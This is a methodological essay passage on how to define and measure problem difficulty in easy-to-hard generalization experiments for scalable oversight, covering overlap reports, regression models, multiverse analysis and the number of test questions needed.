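If the worry is that people can't label hard problems, the right definition of difficulty is people's ability to label a problem correctly, which is the definition Hase and colleagues start from. A researcher could measure this directly by having people with the same expertise as the expected supervisors answer every question independently, then scoring each question by the share of correct answers. The researcher could then train the model on these people's labels, including the wrong ones, instead of the official answers.

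This would be expensive, since ten labels for each of the 1,746 MMLU questions in the study would mean 17,460 labels. Even then, the score of a question that 70% of such people can answer would have a margin of error of about 28 points. Exam records are a cheaper source. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) mentions a 2024 shared task in which teams predicted the difficulty of exam questions and how long people took to answer them, which is another sign of how hard such questions are to label. But exam candidates work under time pressure and usually can't look anything up, so they may fail questions that a paid labeller would get right.

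Model-derived difficulty fits better if the question is which problems a model learns from. Kordi and colleagues point out that models can struggle with tasks people find easy, such as counting, and that human judgements are hard to collect on a large scale. A score from thousands of models may still be wrong for a particular one, because the Rasch model puts questions in the same order of difficulty for every model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows the order to differ by giving each model and each question a position in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the predicted chance of a correct answer. If these model-question interactions are large, a model's own pass rate over many attempts is a better guide to what it finds hard than the shared score.

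A result under one measure can leave the other question open. Suppose the SGR is 95% when problems are split by human labelling success. People could then supply nearly all the useful training data, but the "hard" test problems might be mostly easy for the model. Now suppose the SGR is 40% when problems are split by IRT difficulty. Problems that models find easy are then poor training data for problems they find hard, but people may be able to label many of the hard ones too.

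The most important problems for scalable oversight are hard for both people and models. To test transfer to them, a researcher could split the data by human difficulty, then report results on the hard set separately for problems that models usually solve and problems they usually fail.

### Reporting the overlap between splits

The simplest analysis requires no training. The researcher classifies every question as easy, medium or hard by each available measure. If the split is by grade level, the researcher then reports what share of the hard test questions are also hard by expert rating, IRT difficulty and each of the other measures, and what share of the easy training questions are also easy by those measures. Counting the questions directly is better than estimating these shares from a correlation.

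The examples in each prompt also need checking, because questions that are easy by grade level can be hard by IRT. ARC Challenge questions from each grade are spread roughly evenly over the IRT bins, so a random prompt of ten third- to fifth-grade questions from that set would contain about three from the hardest three bins. About 97% of such prompts would contain at least one.

Overlap shows how well a split separates problems by another measure, but not which measure matters for transfer or whether the few hard questions in an "easy" prompt affected the result. To find out, the researcher would have to remove those questions and rerun the experiment.

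The two main transfer studies include correlations and plots that come close to an overlap report, but neither gives the overlap shares for the splits it used in training.

### Using only problems that every measure agrees on

A stricter test is to train on problems that are easy by every measure and evaluate on problems that are hard by every measure. This removes the objection that an "easy" training set contains problems that are hard by another measure.

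Keeping only the questions that every measure rates as hard, or every measure rates as easy, makes the test much smaller. Hase and colleagues had 3,521 ARC questions for their experiments, after setting 1,000 aside to compute MDL. With cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles, about 1,056 would be hard by any one measure. If three measures were unrelated, about 317 would be hard by any given two, about 95 would be hard by all three, and another 95 would be easy by all three. If each pair of measures had a correlation of 0.3 and the values were normally distributed, about 230 questions would be hard by all three and about 230 would be easy by all three.

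With 95 test questions, and two trained models that differ in correctness on a fifth of them, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 9 points. That is larger than Llama 2 70B's entire gain from ten random ARC examples, which was 5.8 points. Linear probing and QLoRA would be impossible at the study's training size, since each needs 160 training questions.

A less demanding version applies the strict rule only to the training examples. Groups of 95 questions are large enough to supply ten-question prompts, and the test can still use all 1,056 questions that are hard by a given measure.

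The strict rule also widens the difficulty gap. Suppose three unrelated properties contribute equally to true difficulty, and splitting by true difficulty at the usual 30% cutoffs gives an SGR of 40%. In the linear model used earlier for imprecise splits, splitting by one property gives an SGR of 65%. The strict rule compares problems that are easy on all three properties with problems that are hard on all three. These groups differ by 4.0 standard deviations of true difficulty, compared with 2.3 when splitting by true difficulty, and the SGR falls to about zero. A low SGR under the strict rule would therefore partly reflect a more extreme comparison.

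This analysis also cannot show which measure is responsible for a loss, because it discards the problems on which the measures disagree. None of the transfer studies discussed here used a subset of problems on which the measures agree.

### Fitting one regression with every measure

A regression can keep all the problems and estimate the role of each measure separately. Each row of data is one trained model's answer to one test question. Let E be 1 if the model trained on easy data and 0 if it trained on hard data, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the question's difficulty by each measure, in standard deviations from the average. The model is:

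log-odds of a correct answer = a + e × E + Σ bₖ × Dₖ + Σ gₖ × E × Dₖ + question effect + run effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one. Each *b* shows how much harder the test questions get as one measure rises. Each *g* shows whether the disadvantage of easy training data grows with that measure while the others stay fixed. The last two terms allow for unusually hard questions and unusually good training runs, which makes this a generalized linear mixed model.

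In an invented example, *a* = 1, *e* = −0.1, and, for step count, *b* = −0.8 and *g* = −0.3. On a question of average difficulty, the model is right 73% of the time after hard training and 71% after easy training. On a question one standard deviation above average in step count, it is right 55% of the time after hard training and 45% after easy training. If *g* were zero for grade level, the loss from easy training would depend on the number of steps in the test question and not on its grade.

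Low correlations between measures help here, because they make the effects of each measure easier to separate. But the regression has to match the training experiment. If E comes only from a split by grade level, the regression can't show what happens after training on problems with few steps. To test that, the researcher would have to train models on splits by several measures and replace E with the average difficulty of each training set on every measure. The strength of the evidence about those averages would then depend mainly on the number of training runs, not the number of test questions, and five runs per condition would be very few.

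A noisy difficulty label, such as an unreliable expert rating, will tend to have a coefficient that is too small, and a more reliable measure that correlates with it may pick up part of its effect. The results should also include predicted accuracies, because a constant change in log-odds is a larger change in accuracy near 50% than near 95%. Adding the zero-shot model as a third condition would let the researcher calculate an SGR from these accuracies.

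Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results in general. Their report for NIST, the US standards institute, compares mixed models with simple averages of question scores. Mixed models can also estimate each question's difficulty and divide the variation in results among its sources. None of the transfer studies discussed here fitted a regression that combined several difficulty measures with the training condition.

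### Running every defensible split

Even with one measure, there are many ways to choose the cutoffs between easy and hard. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes repeating an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Its example is a pair of studies which reported that the link between women's fertility and religiosity depended on relationship status. Participants who answered "dating or involved with only one partner" could be counted as single, counted as committed, or dropped. Combined with other choices, this gave 120 versions of the first study and 210 of the second. The effect was statistically significant in 7 of the 120 and 88 of the 210. Medium-difficulty problems raise the same issue, because they could be counted as easy, counted as hard, or dropped.

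In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) describe a similar method with three steps. First, the researcher lists all the analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The researcher then runs them and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. Finally, the researcher uses a joint test to check whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect.

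They applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Their 1,728 analyses gave estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 supported the original finding at the usual significance level.

For transfer on ARC, a modest set could include:

- three pairs of cutoffs each for question length, answer length, MDL and grade level;
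- two pairs for Bloom skill;
- one for expert rating, which has only three levels.

That makes 15 splits. Testing each with in-context learning, linear probing and QLoRA would give 45 comparisons between easy and hard training data. Hase and colleagues report that a typical prompting experiment, with 2,000 test questions and five selections of examples, took about 10 hours on four GPUs. Each split needs one experiment with easy data and one with hard data, so prompting alone would take about 300 hours, or 12 to 13 days.

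The plot should show differences in accuracy as well as SGR values. When Hase and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B hard StrategyQA examples without written reasoning, the examples didn't improve its accuracy on hard questions, so there was no supervision gap to recover.

For the joint test, the researcher could shuffle the "easy" and "hard" labels among the finished training runs for each split, recalculate the median difference in accuracy over all the splits, and repeat this many times. This needs no further training. If the difficulty of the training data didn't affect accuracy, the real median should look like the shuffled ones. But a similar median wouldn't prove that easy and hard data are equally good, since the experiment might be too small to detect a difference.

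The main danger is treating different questions as arbitrary versions of one question. Simonsohn and colleagues want to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices while keeping those made for theoretical reasons. Choosing the 25th percentile over the 30th is arbitrary, but defining "hard" as hard for people rather than hard for models changes the question. Results for human and model-derived measures therefore belong in separate plots, or at least need clear labels. If 40 of the 45 comparisons favoured easy data, they wouldn't be 40 independent confirmations, because they would share test questions and a base model.

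Steegen et al. also stress that their method doesn't produce a single value for the strength of the evidence. They recommend responding to widely varying results with better theory and measurement, to reduce the number of defensible choices. Here, that would mean recording how often people label each problem correctly.

Hase and colleagues came closest to this analysis. They used seven measures and several training methods, but only one pair of cutoffs for each measure. Kordi and colleagues varied the training and test bins but not the measure.

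### How many hard questions a test needs

Running more splits doesn't help much if each comparison is too imprecise. Suppose the aim is to distinguish an SGR of 80% from one of 100% on college MMLU questions, and the supervision gap is 8.5 points. Easy data would then have to be 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7 points worse than hard data. Both trained models answer the same questions, so what matters is how often exactly one of them is right. If this happens on 20% of the questions, a 95% interval with a margin of 1.7 points requires:

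n = 1.96² × (0.20 − 0.017²) / 0.017² ≈ 2,650 questions

The study had 603 college questions. With that number, the margin is 3.6 points of accuracy, or 42 percentage points of SGR.

The 8.5-point gap comes from all the MMLU questions in the study, not only the college ones, and the 20% is an assumption. The table shows how the required number of hard questions changes with both:

| Supervision gap | Models differ on 10% | Models differ on 20% | Models differ on 30% |
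|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 points (as on ARC) | 2,850 | 5,710 | 8,560 |
| 8.5 points (as on MMLU) | 1,330 | 2,650 | 3,980 |
| 17 points | 330 | 660 | 990 |

When hard training data improve results twice as much, the test needs only about a quarter as many examples. Choosing a task where hard data help a lot is therefore more useful than lengthening the test.

Even 2,650 questions would often be too few, because if the true SGR were 80%, an interval of this width would exclude 100% only about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that also accounts for the risk of missing a real difference. To detect a difference of 1.7 points 80% of the time, the test would need about 5,400 questions.

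Testing both models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers a formula for two independent proportions and a simulation that accounts for questions that are hard for both models. At an accuracy of about 57%, the formula would require roughly 13,300 questions per model.

The calculation also assumes that the gap is known exactly, that the questions are independent, and that each training condition could have produced only one model. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point between selections of training examples. With one selection per condition, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 1.4 points. The target interval requires a total standard error of at most 0.87 points, so no number of test questions would be enough.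 Averaging over five selections per condition reduces this contribution to about 0.6 points.

On GSM8K, the study had 333 hard problems and an implied gap of about 25 points. If two models differed on 20% of the problems, the formula would give a margin of about 19 percentage points of SGR, and even if they differed on half, it would give only about 30. The published margin is 60, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from the choice of prompt examples, and testing more prompts would help more than adding problems.

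### Datasets with enough annotations

| Dataset | Human measures | Text-based measures | Model-derived measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level, expert rating, Bloom skill | Question and answer length | MDL, and IRT for 1,170 Challenge questions | Small supervision gap |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | School level | Question and answer length | MDL and IRT | 603 college questions |
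| MATH-500 | Competition level | Problem and solution length | IRT | 500 problems |
| GSM8K | None | Step count, question and answer length | IRT for 1,319 test problems | No human label |
| E2H-AMC | Contestants' success, contest rating | Problem length | None in its difficulty scores | Score combines the two human measures |

The IRT entry for MMLU comes from *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), which estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 test questions from the answers of 1,000 models. The test set probably includes most of the questions that Hase and colleagues used, so a researcher could compare school level, MDL and IRT difficulty on the same questions. But the 1,000 models represent only 50 combinations of model family and size, so the IRT scores may reflect errors that related models share.

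Researchers could start an overlap report for ARC's Challenge Set now, because Hase and colleagues released the human labels and Kordi and colleagues released their data and code. Matching the questions in the two collections would show how many of the "easy" training questions in one study were hard in the other.
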